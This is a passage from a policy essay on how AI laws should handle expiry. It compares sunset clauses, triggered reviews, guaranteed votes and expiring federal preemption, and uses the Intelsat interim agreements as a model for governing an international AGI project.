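Suppose an AI model contributes to a disaster three months before the body's end date. One chamber wants stricter rules and the other blames the regulator. If the whole body is about to expire, anyone who can block a bill can threaten to close the body. Judging from Section 702, legislators might respond with extensions of a few weeks, and the disaster's investigators would not know whether they would still have jobs when each extension ended. If only the powers expired, the investigators could carry on, but companies could stop answering their questions.

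A permanent body would keep working after a failed vote, though it might still have the rules that let the disaster happen. A triggered review would begin while the public was still paying attention, which Coffee would welcome, but legislators would know little about the cause. The law could reduce this problem by scheduling the vote six months or a year after the trigger.

An end date intended to guard against capture may instead favour captured regulators, because a company would lobby to renew a regulator it had captured and oppose renewing an independent one. Expiring powers have a similar defect, because companies can accept the renewal of mild powers and fight the renewal of the rest.

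A guaranteed vote would give critics a public occasion to make their case, but they would need evidence from someone independent. Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. If the reviewers used the same methods, they could easily miss the same problems as CAISI.

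Capture usually happens gradually, so there may be no event to trigger a review. De Mooy suggests a trigger for one symptom of bad oversight. If the officials who review AI models repeatedly failed to report on their work, the process could expire or need fresh approval from the legislature. This would press officials who wanted to keep their powers to report, but officials who wanted to end the process could do so by publishing nothing. That risk is realistic, since the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. It would be safer for missing reports to trigger a vote while the body stays in place.

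Expiry works best against an obsolete mandate. Suppose the law covers models above a computing threshold, but the main danger now comes from networks of smaller ones. If the whole body expires, the government loses the staff who understand the new danger along with the outdated rule. If only the body's powers expire, the government drops the rule but keeps the staff. Under a guaranteed vote, the old rule would stay in force if there were no agreement on a replacement, and companies that had adapted to it might defend it. A triggered review might never start, because the founders would have had to foresee this change to set the right trigger.

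A trigger based on ability also needs a reliable measure of that ability. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in estimates of how long tasks take people could shift models' measured time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If time horizons double every four months, an error that large would set off the trigger almost five months early or late. That is acceptable when the trigger starts a review, but much less so when it ends a law.

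In the United States, one chamber can block a renewal, so the safest choice is a permanent body with a regular review and a guaranteed vote. Such a body would keep working through a deadlock. The guarantee would be weaker than it sounds, because each chamber can waive its own rules, as they do for programmes with expired authorisations. But if Congress skipped the vote, the public would still have a regulator, though it would lose a chance to correct the law.

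Legislators could deal with obsolete rules by adding end dates to the most intrusive powers, provided the body could still collect information after those powers lapse. The comparison by Narayanan and colleagues helps show which parts of the law are likely to need revision. Most of the proposals they studied would need skilled staff, so paying for those staff makes sense whichever approach turns out to be right. The proposals differed on which techniques best reduce the risks, so legislators should expect to revise the rules on techniques.

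An end date is less dangerous where the government usually controls the legislature, as in Britain, because the government can renew the law when it wants to. For the same reason, an end date puts less pressure on the government to justify the renewal.

### Should preemption expire too?

If Congress displaces state laws on frontier AI, it also has to decide whether preemption should last longer than the federal protections that replace them. The answer determines who gains when Congress does nothing:

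| What expires | What remains | Who can gain by blocking renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Protections only | Neither federal protections nor the displaced state laws | Companies that want fewer rules |
| Preemption only | Federal protections and any that states add | Supporters of stricter state laws |
| Both | State laws, in states that have them | Supporters of state regulation and opponents of federal rules |
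| Neither | The original bargain | Whoever prefers it to the likely alternatives |

Federal preemption of state laws should never outlast the federal protections. If it did, companies could escape both federal and state rules by blocking one renewal. Letting both expire together prevents this, but people in states without their own laws would lose protection unless companies chose to follow California's rules everywhere.

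The same gap can occur at the start. Khan points out that Congress can preempt state laws in a day, whereas CAISI may need years to develop its standards and evaluations. In the meantime, states couldn't enforce laws that already work, and the federal system wouldn't be ready. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal evaluations were running. Companies that wanted a single national rule would then have a reason to help CAISI get the staff and money it needed.

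Defaults also matter each time the government tests a model. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI did not finish the evaluation by a deadline. De Mooy also wants models to be released if the deadline passes, unless the government cites a legal power to restrict them and gives its reasons. This default prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it makes the rule depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. If an approaching end date led evaluators to resign, more models would reach the market untested even before the law expired.

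### Intelsat's interim agreements

Accidentally ending an international body would be especially hard to reverse, because several governments would have to agree to bring it back. One model that avoids this risk is Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s that owned and ran a network of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, suggests it as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The paper takes no position on whether governments should start such a project.

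The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed Intelsat's interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress had committed the United States to a global system. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, according to Forethought. Important decisions required its votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of these decisions, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so they and the United States could then pass such a decision without the European members.

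In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate again later. A US position paper of February 1964, printed in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, said that American bargaining power might be "at its peak during the early years", while the country had a monopoly on the technology. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the final structure. The interim arrangement let both sides postpone their hardest disagreements, which is one reason they reached it so quickly.

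The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) set a timetable for the second negotiation. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months. The members aimed to have a new agreement in force by 1 January 1970. Article XV kept the interim agreement in effect until the new one entered into force, so it had a deadline for review but no expiry date.

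The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim one, and took effect in February 1973, three years later than the negotiators had planned. It capped the US share of the vote at 40 percent and allowed separate regional systems under certain conditions. Management passed from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979.

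The United States could have kept its better terms by refusing any new agreement. It probably gave way partly because other countries' technology was improving and they could eventually build their own systems. It had also already got much of what it wanted. According to Forethought, the United States cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and was willing to give up later influence to control them. We can't tell from one case which reason mattered more.

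Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, tentatively favours a joint project and includes a draft treaty. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and major decisions would need a two-thirds majority. The treaty would be interim, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The fixed date matters because members who liked the interim terms might otherwise deny for decades that anyone had built AGI.

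The comparison is weakest on bargaining power. Everyone at the 1964 talks expected America's lead to shrink, so its partners could safely wait. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI grows. At the current doubling time, there would be 15 doublings in five years. Even if AI's performance on real work lagged far behind its benchmark results, the country that controlled the project might no longer need its partners' consent.

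The 2026 note therefore adds physical safeguards. Leaders of every founding member could shut down the project's data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide the files among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These safeguards would probably do more than the date to get the United States to renegotiate, because its partners could stop the project if it refused.
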